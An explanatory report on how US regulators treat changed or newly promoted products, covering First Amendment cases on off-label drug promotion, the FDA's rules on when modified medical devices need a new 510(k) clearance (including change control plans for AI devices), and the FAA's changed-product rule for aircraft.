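Both laws applied to gabapentin, which the FDA approved in 1993, under the brand name Neurontin, as an add-on treatment for epilepsy. Its maker, Warner-Lambert, promoted it for pain, migraine and other conditions, including bipolar disorder, for which a placebo had done as well or better in a trial. A former employee sued in 1996, and in 2004 the company, by then part of Pfizer, pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $430 million, including a criminal fine of $240 million. Sales of the drug in 2003 alone were well over $2 billion, so a company might have regarded the penalty as a cost of doing business. The 83 per cent off-label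 share that Radley and colleagues found for 2001 is probably partly the result of the illegal promotion.

### The free-speech cases from 1998 to 2015

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects commercial speech, such as advertising, though less strongly than political speech. Under a test that the Supreme Court set in 1980, the government may restrict commercial speech that is misleading or concerns something illegal. It may restrict other commercial speech only if the restriction directly advances a substantial government interest and is no more extensive than necessary. The outcomes of most disputes about off-label promotion have depended on whether the government could have used a milder measure.

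In 1996 the FDA issued guidance limiting when companies could give doctors journal articles and textbook chapters about off-label uses, or support educational seminars on them. The Washington Legal Foundation, a group that litigates against business regulation, challenged the limits, and in 1998 a federal judge in Washington, Royce Lamberth, ruled for it. He rejected the idea that the government could keep truthful research from trained doctors in case they misused it. He accepted that the government has a substantial interest in encouraging companies to seek approval for new uses, and that limiting promotion serves that interest. But he thought it was enough to require companies to disclose that the FDA had not approved the use and that they had a financial stake in it.

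In 1997, while the case was under way, Congress passed a law that let a company distribute articles on an unapproved use if it had applied for approval of that use, or if it promised to run the trials and apply, normally within three years. Lamberth struck down this law as well. In 2000, the FDA told the appeals court that the law and the guidance only created a safe harbour, describing conduct the agency would not use against a company. The court then set aside Lamberth's ruling as moot, without deciding the constitutional question. The 1997 provision lapsed in 2006.

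**Western States (2002).** Some pharmacies mix custom medicines, for example a liquid version of a tablet for a child who can't swallow pills. Congress had exempted these medicines from the FDA's approval process on condition that the pharmacies did not advertise particular ones. A group of pharmacies sued, and the Supreme Court struck down the condition five to four. The majority agreed that preserving the approval process was important and that the government needed some way to distinguish a pharmacy from an unlicensed drug factory. But they held that the government could have done this without restricting speech, for instance by limiting the quantities pharmacies could make. Justice Breyer, dissenting, argued that advertising would create demand for untested drugs among patients who didn't need them.

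**Sorrell (2011)** concerned a Vermont law on prescribing records, not off-label use. Unless a doctor consented, the law barred pharmacies from selling that doctor's prescribing records for marketing and barred drug companies from using them in marketing. IMS Health, which ran the survey that Radley and colleagues used, was one of the data companies that sued. The Supreme Court struck down the law by six votes to three because it singled out one kind of message (marketing) and one kind of speaker (drug companies), while researchers and others could still use the same records. Such restrictions must meet a stricter test. Limits on off-label promotion are open to the same objection, since an academic may recommend an off-label use in a lecture but the maker's sales representative may not.

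**Caronia (2012).** Alfred Caronia was a sales representative for Xyrem, a powerful sedative that the FDA had approved for certain symptoms of narcolepsy. Investigators recorded him telling a doctor that it could also treat fibromyalgia, insomnia and other conditions, and a jury convicted him of conspiring to introduce a misbranded drug. The federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont threw out the conviction by two votes to one. The majority held that the government had prosecuted him for his words alone, and that it could not prosecute someone for truthful statements about a lawful use of an approved drug. It suggested that the government could instead use measures such as warnings, limits on the number of off-label prescriptions, or a ban on particularly dangerous uses. The dissenting judge, Debra Ann Livingston, argued that companies would have little reason to seek approval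 for a new use if they could promote it without approval.

The government had not argued that Caronia's claims were false, so the court did not have to decide whether Xyrem worked for fibromyalgia. The FDA had already refused an application to approve the drug for that use in 2010, after its advisers voted 20 to 2 against approval.

**Amarin (2015).** The FDA had approved Vascepa, a drug made from fish oil, for people with very high levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Amarin, its maker, then ran a trial in people with moderately high levels who were already taking statins, and the drug lowered their triglycerides too. The FDA refused to approve this use because trials of other drugs had cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides prevents heart attacks in such patients. Amarin sued for the right to tell doctors about its results. A federal judge in New York, Paul Engelmayer,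 followed *Caronia* and barred the FDA from treating truthful and non-misleading statements as misbranding. He also reviewed Amarin's proposed statements and chose wording that he considered accurate. The FDA settled the following year and agreed to abide by the ruling for Vascepa.

### Facteau and the sinus device

The government began to recover in cases where it could point to conduct as well as speech. In *Vascular Solutions*, a Texas case about a medical device, prosecutors said they would prove misbranding by conduct alone, and the judge rejected the company's free-speech defence. The jury then acquitted the company and its chief executive (Tyler, *U.S. v. Facteau*).

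*Facteau* involved Stratus, a small device that surgeons place in the sinuses. Acclarent designed it to release a steroid over ten to fourteen days. The evidence at trial indicated that William Facteau, the chief executive, and Patrick Fabian, who ran sales, expected the FDA to demand much more testing for a steroid device than for a plain spacer. Acclarent therefore told the FDA that Stratus was a spacer for use with saline, similar to one already on the market, and obtained 510(k) clearance on that basis. It later asked to add drug delivery, and the FDA refused in 2007. From 2008 the company marketed Stratus almost entirely for use with the steroid. Its sales staff learned to say that the steroid Kenalog-40 was the only agent that worked optimally with it.

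In 2016 a jury convicted Facteau and Fabian of misdemeanours for distributing an adulterated and misbranded device, and acquitted them of the felony charges. The judge fined Facteau $1 million and Fabian $500,000. She had told the jury that truthful speech "cannot be a criminal act in and of itself" but could be evidence of one. They argued on appeal that allowing speech as evidence in this way indirectly punished them for it.

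In December 2023 the appeals court for Massachusetts and neighbouring states upheld the convictions. It relied mainly on a 1993 Supreme Court case about an assault, in which the attacker's words had proved that he chose his victim by race. In the same way, the court said, what the Acclarent executives said about Stratus helped to show what they meant it for. It distinguished *Caronia* on the grounds that:

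- the prosecutors in *Facteau* also had internal messages about strategy and the design of the device itself;
- the jury had convicted because the device lacked clearance for its real use, which has less to do with speech than a charge of inadequate directions;
- Facteau and Fabian made decisions about the product, whereas Caronia's whole job was to talk about it.

The Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2024. Tyler considers *Facteau* a significant victory for the government after more than fifteen years of losses. The law firm Ropes & Gray, which had filed a brief supporting part of the defence, calls it the most important ruling on off-label speech in nearly a decade, but thinks the line between speech as evidence and speech as the crime itself is still far from clear. Because *Facteau* involved strong evidence of concealment, it also gives little indication of what would happen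 to a company that simply sent doctors accurate articles.

### Vanda and the 2025 guidance

The FDA addressed that situation in January 2025 in *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information*. Under this guidance, a company may send doctors scientifically sound publications about an unapproved use of an approved product. The company should include the information doctors need to judge the research's strengths and weaknesses, and state that the product's safety and effectiveness for that use have not been established. If the company follows these recommendations, the FDA does not intend to treat the communication "standing alone as evidence of a new intended use", according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on off-label communications*. The company does not have to submit the material to the FDA when first sending it out.

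Mondaq's *FDA Finalizes Its SIUU Guidance* explains that the accepted research ranges from randomised trials, which the FDA considers the most rigorous, to some uncontrolled and observational studies. The policy does not cover communications with patients. Its status is slightly uncertain, because the document originally carried a notice that it was not for current implementation while the White House budget office reviewed its paperwork requirements. The FDA's website listed it as final in March 2026, but it is unclear whether that review has ended.

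Vanda Pharmaceuticals challenged the guidance in a Texas lawsuit in April 2025, three months after the FDA issued it. Vanda sells Hetlioz, which the FDA has approved for two rare sleep problems, and wants to sell it for jet lag as well. Together with a doctor and a patient, it sued for the right to send doctors three peer-reviewed studies with its own summaries. It objected to saying that the drug's effectiveness for jet lag was not established, because it believes that it is. Steptoe expected the FDA to reply that the guidance is not binding and only recommends the statement, and that the legality of Vanda's sales depends on its intentions rather than its speech.

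The court never ruled on the question. In October 2025 Vanda Pharmaceuticals (2025) announced that it would drop the suit under an agreement in which the FDA promised to review the jet lag application again by January 2026. The company's quarterly report for mid-2026 lists no new suit of this kind.

The application itself is still in dispute. The FDA first refused it in 2019. In August 2025, in a separate case, a federal appeals court held that the agency had wrongly denied the company a hearing, which it may not do when there is a genuine dispute about a material fact (Arnold & Porter's *The Demise of FDA's Administrative Summary Judgment Standard* (2025) analyses the ruling). The FDA refused the application again in January 2026, after the promised review. Vanda Pharmaceuticals reports that the FDA has since granted a hearing, which should begin on December 14, 2026.

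Vanda simulated jet lag by moving its volunteers' bedtimes five or eight hours earlier. By the company's account, the FDA accepted that the drug had shown "positive efficacy" in these trials. But in its latest refusal, the agency did not think the trials were close enough to a real flight, with its noise, confinement and thinner air, according to BioSpace's *Vanda Slides After FDA Again Rejects Hetlioz For Jet Lag*. Vanda replies that researchers widely accept the method. The reason for the refusal matters to the argument about speech because an accurate summary of the trials could still lead doctors to a conclusion that the FDA has rejected.

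### How far the limits have eroded

Companies can say much more about unapproved uses than they could in the 1990s, but how much depends on whom they are talking to.

| Audience | What a company may say about an unapproved use | Where the permission comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | It may share sound studies, with their limitations and a statement that the use is unproven | FDA guidance of January 2025, which is not binding |
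| Insurers and committees that choose which drugs to cover | It may give truthful information about the product and studies of it, with required disclosures | A federal statute for uses under investigation; an FDA draft of June 2026 would extend this to any unapproved use |
| Patients | The FDA has offered no comparable protection | None, apart from the court rulings |

The Supreme Court has never decided an off-label promotion case. In New York, Connecticut and Vermont, *Caronia* protects truthful speech from prosecution when the case rests on that speech alone. Elsewhere the protection is less certain, and even *Caronia* may not help a company whose emails or product design reveal a plan to sell for an unapproved use. Steptoe points out that in 1996 the FDA said the law prohibited companies from promoting unapproved uses, but it now argues that the law prohibits selling for those uses and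 that promotion is merely evidence. The FDA and the Justice Department still enforce the limits.

The free-speech argument starts from the legality of off-label use. A doctor may prescribe the drug and any professor may recommend it, so it seems odd to silence the company, which often knows the most about it. Doctors can assess a study for themselves, and the government can require disclosures or publish its own view. Steptoe adds that the FDA should ban any use it considers dangerous. The 2001 figures give this argument some support, because nearly three-quarters of off-label use had little or no scientific backing even though limits on promotion were stricter then. The figures do not measure how much worse the problem would have been without any limits.

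The FDA replies that companies run trials largely because they cannot promote a new use without them, and preserving this incentive is one of the interests it cites in the 2025 guidance. In 2017 it set out its case in a 60-page memo that cited new research on off-label use and adverse reactions, according to Pink Sheet's *First Amendment Does Not Block Off-Label Enforcement Actions, FDA Reiterates*.

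Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that promoting a new use would bring in $300 million in profit, and that a trial costs $100 million and has an even chance of success. If the company may promote the use only after approval, the trial is worth running because it earns $50 million on average (half of $300 million, minus the cost). If the company may promote the use without approval, it makes $300 million without a trial. Running one would reduce that to $50 million on average, assuming that failure ended the sales, so the company has a financial incentive not to test whether the drug works for the new use.

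Real companies have other reasons to run trials, because approval allows them to advertise to patients and makes insurers more likely to pay. Amarin had begun a trial of more than 8,000 patients before it went to court, and winning the right to promote did not stop the company from finishing it. But the trial was already well under way by then, and it could support a claim about preventing heart attacks, which is worth far more than one about triglycerides. In 2018 Amarin reported that 17.2 per cent of patients on Vascepa had a heart attack, stroke or other serious cardiovascular event, against 22.0 per cent on placebo, and the FDA approved a new use on that basis in 2019.

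The FDA's argument about incentives seems sound, but its means of protecting them has become unreliable. It can still punish a company that conceals its plans, as Acclarent did, but it would struggle to punish one that circulates accurate articles with the right disclaimer. Insurers may now do as much as the speech rules to keep trials worthwhile, since they can refuse to pay for an expensive drug until there is good evidence for the use. This makes the FDA's 2026 draft guidance on insurers important. Under the draft, the FDA would not object if companies gave insurers truthful information about any unapproved use, including one that nobody is studying, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance On Payor Communications To Address Statutory Changes*. Companies would have to describe the limitations of their studies and correct outdated information. But if they could persuade insurers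 to pay based on this information, they would have less reason to run a trial.

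## Comparing a modified medical device with the one already cleared

A drug company needs evidence from trials to add a use to its label, but a device company can often get 510(k) clearance by comparing its device with a predicate device instead.

Two devices are substantially equivalent if they have the same intended use and the same technological characteristics. If only the technology differs, the company must show with data that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate, the device already cleared, and the differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. The maker of an infusion pump with a new touchscreen might show in the laboratory that the pump delivers fluid accurately, and in a simulated ward that nurses make no more errors with it than with the predicate. The maker would probably not need to run a trial in patients.

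Two other routes don't depend on a predicate. The riskiest devices, such as heart valves, need premarket approval, which requires the company to show that the device itself is safe and effective. A novel, lower-risk device can go through De Novo classification, and later devices can use it as their predicate.

### The trigger for a new clearance

The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) requires a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. Because of the word "could", a company must file for a change that could have a significant effect even if its own tests find no problems.

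A company that decides a change doesn't cross this line signs a record of its reasons, known in the industry as a letter to file, and can then sell the changed device. The FDA doesn't receive the letter, but it expects the letter to justify the decision and says that answering "yes" or "no" to each of its questions is not enough.

The company also has a financial interest in whether a changed device needs a new 510(k). The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that a new 510(k) can be costly and slow, while selling a changed device without a necessary clearance can lead to a recall or prosecution. A company that files is certain to bear the cost, while one that wrongly skips filing is penalized only if someone notices.

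In 2011, the FDA tried to update its 1997 guidance on these decisions. Manufacturers claimed that the new draft would greatly increase submissions, and in 2012 Congress took the unusual step of withdrawing it by law, according to Sidley (2017), another law firm. The draft never took effect, so nobody knows whether the manufacturers were right. When the FDA replaced the 1997 guidance in 2017, it said it did not intend to change its policy significantly.

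### The questions in the 2017 guidance

The guidance consists of flowcharts, but manufacturers may satisfy the regulation another way. A change meant to significantly improve safety or effectiveness, such as adding an alarm to a pump, probably needs a new 510(k). For any other change, the company works through questions about the label, the design and the materials. Laboratory tests have their own flowchart.

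**Labelling.** The company probably has to file for a new clearance if it wants to relabel a single-use device as reusable, sell a prescription device over the counter, or name a new disease or group of patients. Narrowing the label, for example by dropping one of three cleared uses, usually needs only a letter to file. If none of these apply, the company assesses whether the new label alters the risks. Moving a device from the operating theatre to the recovery room may not alter them, since professionals supervise both, but moving it to patients' homes probably does.

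A company can also extend a device to a new patient group by changing its instructions, even if the official statement of use stays the same. The FDA gives the example of a device that patients use when they have symptoms. If the company rewrites the directions to recommend daily use with or without symptoms, it is selling a preventive device to healthy people and probably needs a new clearance.

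**Design.** A change in how the device is controlled, how it works or what kind of energy it uses will usually require a 510(k). Replacing mains power with a battery usually requires one, for example, partly because people will then carry the device to new places. For a smaller design change, the company files a 510(k) if the change affects how people use the device, creates or significantly alters a risk, or would need clinical data to check. Otherwise, the company runs its usual tests and reconsiders the decision if a result is unexpected.

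**Materials.** The main concern is a new material that touches the patient or carries a fluid into the patient's body. If the material might be harmful, the company can avoid filing only if it already uses the same material, processed the same way, in a similar cleared or approved device of its own. That device's contact with the body must be at least as long and as risky. A competitor's use of the material normally doesn't count, because the competitor may make it differently.

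The company has to judge a new risk before it takes its safeguards into account. In one of the FDA's examples, customers complain that a fluid-heating device is slow, so the manufacturer fits a stronger heater, which raises the severity of a possible burn from tolerable to unacceptable. Even if the manufacturer then added a cut-out that brought the risk back down, it would still need a new 510(k). This rule is sensible because otherwise a company could cite an untested safeguard as its reason for skipping review.

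The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) covers software separately, with four questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect? If so, the company can usually document it and go ahead.
2. Does it only return the device to its cleared specification? Again, a letter to file is usually enough.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, or does it require a new or altered control against such harm? If so, the company probably has to file.
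4. Could it significantly affect how well the device does its medical job? If so, the company probably has to file.

The difference between restoring a specification and changing it can be subtle. In two of the FDA's examples, a laboratory analyser mixes new records with old ones. In one, a programmer made a coding error, and the company can correct it and file a letter. In the other, the written requirement was wrong, so the company has to change the specification and go on to the questions about risk.

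Companies also have to judge software risks differently from mechanical ones. Engineers can estimate how often a part will wear out, but a software fault occurs every time the same conditions arise. If the company can't estimate the probability of harm, the FDA tells it to judge the risk by the severity of the harm alone.

### One infusion pump and three changes

Suppose a company has clearance for a hospital infusion pump for adults and wants to use a new plastic in the tubing, fix the alarm that warns of a blocked line, and sell the pump for use on newborns. The table applies the FDA's questions to two versions of each change.

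| Change | What decides the matter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New plastic, which the company already uses in another cleared tube that carries fluid into the blood | The processing, duration of contact and performance are the same | Letter to file |
| New plastic, which only a competitor uses | The competitor's formula or processing may differ | New 510(k) |
| The alarm should sound after 10 seconds but takes 30, and the company corrects the code | The fix restores the cleared specification | Letter to file |
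| The specification allows 30 seconds, and the company shortens it to 10 to prevent injuries | The change alters a control against serious harm | New 510(k) |
| The label adds newborn babies | They differ from adults in ways that affect risk | New 510(k) |
| The label drops frail elderly adults | The new use lies within the old one | Probably a letter to file |

To decide whether a patient group is new, the company compares demographics, diagnosis, prognosis, other illnesses and likely complications. Newborn babies differ from adults on several of these. They also receive tiny volumes of fluid, so a flow error that an adult would hardly notice could be a dangerous overdose. Redesigning the pump to work only at a newborn's flow rates would change its use even if the label stayed the same. The FDA gives the example of a urinary catheter so thin that it works only in children.

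The company may not have to test its pump on newborns to file a 510(k) for them. It could name as its predicate another pump cleared for newborns and show that its own performs as well. As with drugs, a doctor may already use the adult pump for a baby without any new clearance.

If the company makes several changes at once, it must assess them separately and together. It can release a harmless software fix while it waits for clearance of the newborn label, if the fix works independently of the other change. It should mention the fix in the application if the original 510(k) would have described that feature.

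### The Olympus duodenoscope

A duodenoscope is a flexible tube with a camera, which doctors pass through the mouth into the top of the small intestine, often to treat blocked bile ducts. A small lever at the tip steers the instruments. Hospitals must clean and disinfect each scope between patients. In older Olympus models, the wire that moved the lever ran through an open channel, which staff had to flush. Olympus sealed the channel in a new model, the TJF-Q180V, to keep fluid out.

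Olympus decided that its redesigned duodenoscope did not need a new 510(k) and began selling it in the United States in 2010. Bacteria could get past the seal into places staff could not clean. In *Preventable Tragedies* (2016), the minority staff of the US Senate's health committee linked sealed-channel duodenoscopes made by Olympus and others to at least 25 outbreaks of antibiotic-resistant infection between 2012 and spring 2015, affecting at least 250 patients worldwide. An investigator had warned Olympus about the design after a Dutch outbreak in 2012, but the company did not alert American hospitals until 2015.

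The FDA eventually told Olympus that it needed clearance, and the company applied in late 2014. The agency left the scope on the market in the meantime because Olympus supplied most of the country's duodenoscopes and doctors used them in more than half a million procedures a year. In January 2016 the FDA cleared a version with a tighter seal, and Olympus recalled about 4,400 scopes to refit them. By then it had sold the model for more than five years without clearance. In 2018 the company pleaded guilty to failing to file required reports about infections and agreed to pay $85 million, but the charges did not concern the missing clearance.

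A new 510(k) in 2010 might not have prevented the outbreaks. The FDA did not finalise its stricter advice on cleaning tests for reusable devices until 2015, so its reviewers might have accepted the seal. Clearance in 2016 did not solve the problem either. In 2019 the FDA reported that up to 5.4 per cent of samples from duodenoscopes in hospital use, including other manufacturers' scopes, contained bacteria of high concern. But with an application in 2010, the FDA would at least have known that the design had changed, and somebody outside the company would have examined the seal before hospitals bought the device. The case also shows how hard it is to enforce the clearance requirement once a device is in use, since by 2014 hospitals depended on this one.

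### Small steps along a chain of predicates

The FDA requires a company to compare each changed device with the version the agency last cleared, not with the latest modified version. This limits how far a device can change without a new clearance. Even if the company documented each earlier change in a letter to file, it must seek a new clearance once the changes together are significant.

But each new clearance does set a new starting point, and the cleared device can then serve as a predicate for other companies. The definition of substantial equivalence doesn't require a comparison with the first device in the chain. Suppose tests can't distinguish two tubes whose bursting pressures differ by 5 per cent or less. If each new tube is 5 per cent weaker than its predicate, the tenth will have about 60 per cent of the original's strength, even though every comparison was favourable. Aircraft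 families can drift in the same way.

The first device may not have been a good standard. When Congress brought devices under FDA control in 1976, it allowed companies to use products already on sale as predicates, and nobody had systematically tested most of those products for safety or effectiveness. A company may also use a recalled device as a predicate, unless the FDA has taken it off the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded.

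Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the full chain of earlier devices behind DePuy's ASR XL hip, in which a metal ball moves in a metal cup. The chain included 95 devices and went back more than five decades, to early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had largely abandoned. The ASR XL reached the American market through a 510(k) without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after about 93,000 patients worldwide had received one and British data showed that around one in eight needed the implant replaced within five years.

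The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, to examine the whole system. In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), its committee concluded that 510(k) clearance is generally not an evaluation of safety and effectiveness, and can't become one while the test is equivalence to an earlier device. It recommended that the FDA design a replacement rather than keep adjusting the process. The committee said the available data on devices in use were too poor to tell whether cleared devices were generally dangerous. The FDA declined to abolish the process. It has since encouraged companies to choose better predicates, and its 2023 draft guidance advised them to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls.

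### Clearance history and recalls

Two studies published together in *JAMA* in January 2023 examined whether problems pass from predicates to the devices cleared by comparison with them. In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia and colleagues began with 156 devices that had gone through the 510(k) process and had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious recall category, for products that could well cause serious injury or death. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of these (44 per cent) had at least one predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Having such a predicate was associated with about 6.4 times the risk of a Class I recall compared with matched devices (confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

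Of the 156 recalled devices, 104 had also served as predicates for the clearance of later devices, and about half of those had at least one descendant with a Class I recall.

*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls* (Everhart and colleagues) started from clearances rather than recalls, which gives a better estimate of how common recalls are. Of 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 onwards, 4,007 (11.4 per cent) later had a Class I or Class II recall. Several features of the applications were associated with a higher chance of recall, including the use of a predicate that was under recall at the time.

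Neither study shows that the choice of predicate caused the recalls. Some devices, such as infusion pumps and ventilators, are complex and can kill when they fail, so both the old and new versions are more likely to have serious recalls. Matching can only partly correct for this. A manufacturer may also have fixed the predicate's fault before anyone copied the design, and many recalls result from a bad production batch or a labelling error. On the other hand, recalls miss faults that nobody reports. Even so, the association in the first study is strong enough that, when a predicate has been recalled, reviewers should at least ask whether the new device shares the fault.

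AI-enabled devices are now part of the same predicate chains. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) found that more than a third of the AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021 descended from devices with no AI component. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee and colleagues found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been involved in 182 recall events, and that about 43 per cent of these recalls occurred within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation. This is also only an association, and the devices differed in age and in how many hospitals used them.

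### Approving changes in advance

The ordinary rule is awkward for software that learns from data. In one FDA example, a company that alters the algorithm a hospital monitor uses to detect dangerous heart rhythms needs a new 510(k), because the change affects which rhythms the monitor catches. A company that retrained such an algorithm four times a year would need four clearances, so it might retrain less often and leave known errors in place.

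In December 2022 Congress amended the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act by adding section 515C, which lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan. The company describes its future changes in its application for the original device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without seeking separate authorisation for each significant one (Foley & Lardner, *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*). The FDA published final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. The guidance applies to 510(k) clearance, De Novo classification and premarket approval (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

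A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises as the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Consider a hypothetical program that flags chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung so that a radiologist looks at them first:

- The company lists the changes, for instance retraining the program on more images and adding two new brands of X-ray machine.
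- It sets out where the new images will come from, how it will keep test images separate from training images, and what score an update must reach. An update might have to find at least 92 per cent of collapsed lungs, overall and in each main patient group. The company also says how it will release an update and tell users about it.
- It explains what could go wrong, such as the program getting better on one brand of machine and worse on another, and how its tests would reveal this.

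If an update passes, the company documents the result and releases the update. If it fails, the company may not release it under the plan. Changing the pass mark afterwards would depart from the plan and could require a new application.

A plan can't cover a change in intended use. The FDA also generally expects the planned changes to stay within the device's indications, although it may accept an exception such as compatibility with other equipment. In the example, the company could not use its plan to start diagnosing pneumonia or to sell the program to patients at home. It also could not write a plan that only promised to improve the algorithm, because the FDA wants changes specific enough for the company to test.

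To limit drift, Congress also requires any other company that uses the X-ray program as a predicate to compare its own device with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not with a later one produced under the plan.

Companies were using such plans before the law changed. In February 2020 the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, which uses AI to help medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, along with a plan for future modifications to it. Ropes & Gray considers the plans particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve over time.

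The plans have a clear advantage over letters to file because the FDA sees the test and the pass mark before the company knows the result. This is like choosing a drug trial's main outcome in advance. Patients also get improvements sooner, and a company has less reason to avoid fixing its software.

The main objection to approving updates in advance is that FDA reviewers don't examine each one before release, so they rely on the company to run the tests honestly and on the plan to cover the failures that matter. Repeated testing also creates a statistical problem. If a company tests twenty updates that are all slightly worse than the limit, and each has a 2.5 per cent chance of wrongly passing, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will pass. Using the same test images every time would make this worse, since the developers would gradually learn which changes raise the score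 on those images.

A plan is also limited by the evidence for the original device. If the company never showed that flagging X-rays helps patients, evidence that an update flags them slightly more accurately doesn't show it either. The plans seem most defensible for narrow devices with a measurable task and reliable ways to check the answers, which is a much easier case than a general-purpose AI model.

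## Comparing a changed aircraft with the type already certified

An aircraft maker compares a changed design with the model it is changing, known as the baseline product, whereas a device company can pick another company's product as its predicate. The FAA then asks whether the design change is so extensive that the aircraft needs a new type certificate and, if not, whether the change is "significant".

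### Substantial and significant changes

Regulators call a change substantial if it needs a new certificate under section 21.19 of the Code of Federal Regulations. According to the FAA's guidance for applicants, *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), a change is substantial when most of the existing evidence no longer applies. The *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) of the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, an industry committee that advises the FAA, gives the example of replacing four wing-mounted engines with two. After a substantial change, the whole aircraft must meet current rules.

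A smaller change can go on an amended certificate. Under section 21.101 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Designation of applicable regulations*, such a change is automatically significant if the aircraft does not keep its general configuration or principles of construction, for example because the maker replaces a metal wing with a composite one. It is also significant if it invalidates the assumptions used for certification, as when the maker pressurises an unpressurised cabin, which subjects the fuselage to forces it was not designed for.

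A change that is not significant can keep earlier editions of the rules. A significant one normally has to meet the current rules, but the maker can still use an earlier edition of a rule if:

- the change does not affect the part in question;
- the newer rule "would not contribute materially to the level of safety"; or
- complying with the newer rule would be "impractical".

A maker can cite an aircraft's service record as evidence that a newer rule would add little to that aircraft's safety. A maker that instead calls the rule impractical accepts that it would make the aircraft safer but argues that the burden of complying would be out of proportion to the benefit.

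The maker can't use an older edition of the rules than the one that applied to its baseline product. Airliners must also meet the separate safety rules in part 26, whether or not a change is significant. If no rule adequately covers a novel feature, the FAA writes a special condition for it. Aircraft of up to 6,000 pounds can generally keep their old rules unless the FAA finds a change significant in some area.

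### A re-engined airliner, step by step

Suppose the FAA certified a twin-engine airliner in the 1990s, and in February 2023 the maker applies to fit new engines that burn less fuel but are heavier and have larger fans. It also wants to install a new galley. (The engines and the dates follow a study case in the committee's addendum. The rest is invented.) The FAA's guidance has eight steps:

1. The maker identifies the baseline product and lists every change, including any change in what the aircraft can do, such as flying higher.
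2. It checks that the change is not substantial. The aircraft still has two engines in the same places, and most of the evidence about its cabin and doors still applies, so an amended certificate is enough.
3. It decides whether to meet the latest rules anyway. This maker wants to keep some of the older ones.
4. It groups related changes. The engines, the pylons that hold them and the reinforcement of the wing form one group, and the galley is separate.
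5. It proposes a classification for each group, which the FAA can reject. The new engines alter the aircraft's handling and the loads on its structure, so that group is significant. The galley is not.
6. It works out which areas the significant group affects and lists the rules it proposes to meet. The joint between the wing and the fuselage counts as affected, even though nobody has altered it, because it now carries different loads.
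7. It can argue, for any affected area, that the latest rule would add too little safety or be impractical.
8. The FAA checks that the resulting set of rules is adequate. It can require a newer rule even for a change that is not significant, for instance if the old rules don't deal properly with the effect of lightning on electronics.

The maker planned to finish in December 2027, but the project slips by two years. An application to change an airliner lasts five years, so the maker has to choose a later application date, and in the study case it chooses February 2025. By then the FAA has amended the airliner rules four more times. One amendment, from September 2024, revised the system safety rule, which covers how equipment failures could endanger the aircraft. The new engine controls must meet the revised version, but the maker asks for an exception for existing systems that it has adapted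 only slightly. If the FAA agrees, the certification basis looks like this:

| Part of the aircraft | Rules it must meet | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New engines, pylons and wing reinforcement | Those of February 2025 | They belong to a significant change |
| Joint between wing and fuselage | Those of February 2025 | The change affects it |
| Existing systems, slightly adapted | Those of February 2025, but with the previous system safety rule | The revised rule would add little safety here |
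| New galley | Those of the 1990s | It is a separate change and not significant |
| Cargo compartments | Those of the 1990s | The change does not affect them |

An airliner delivered in 2030 could therefore have cargo compartments that meet 1990s fire rules. This is realistic, since in another of the committee's study cases, a re-engined aircraft meets the 2016 rules except for three on fire extinguishers and cargo compartments, where it meets older versions.

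### Why regulators let older rules persist

Cost was a main consideration when the FAA adopted the changed-product rule in 2000. In the rule's preamble (Federal Register, 2000), the FAA added that manufacturers need to know early which rules will apply so they can settle the design and promise customers a certain level of performance.

Airlines often prefer a changed version of an aircraft they already fly because they can keep much of their pilot training, maintenance and stock of spare parts. Familiar cockpits may also help pilots avoid mistakes when they move between versions. But the airlines' preference gives manufacturers a commercial reason to keep an old design even where a newer one would be safer.

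The best safety argument for older rules is that they can make partial improvements affordable. Under the committee's proposed examples, a helicopter owner could fit a more crashworthy seat or fuel system, and it would not count as a significant change. If each improvement required bringing every affected area up to the latest rules, the owner might keep the old equipment.

The same argument for a whole airliner depends on the alternative. Suppose a changed version would cut the accident rate by 20 per cent and enter service in five years, while a new type would cut it by 40 per cent but take ten. If both flew the same amount each year once in service, they would have prevented the same number of accidents after fifteen years, and the new type would have prevented more from then on. Airliners often stay in production for decades, so the changed version is better in the long run only if the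 maker would otherwise have built nothing, or if the new type follows soon afterwards.

### How successive changes add up

An aircraft changed in small steps is unlikely to meet the test for a new certificate, even if the changes add up to a large one. If each new version made 15 per cent of the existing evidence obsolete, no version would come close to the FAA's threshold of "most". But after five versions, only about 44 per cent of the evidence for the original design would still apply, so a maker going straight from that design to the fifth new version would need a new certificate.

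The fifth version may still be safe, since the maker had to show that each change complied at the time. But an old part and a new part may interact dangerously in a way that nobody had reason to study at any single step. Some parts may also meet only the rules applied to the first design, because no change ever affected them.

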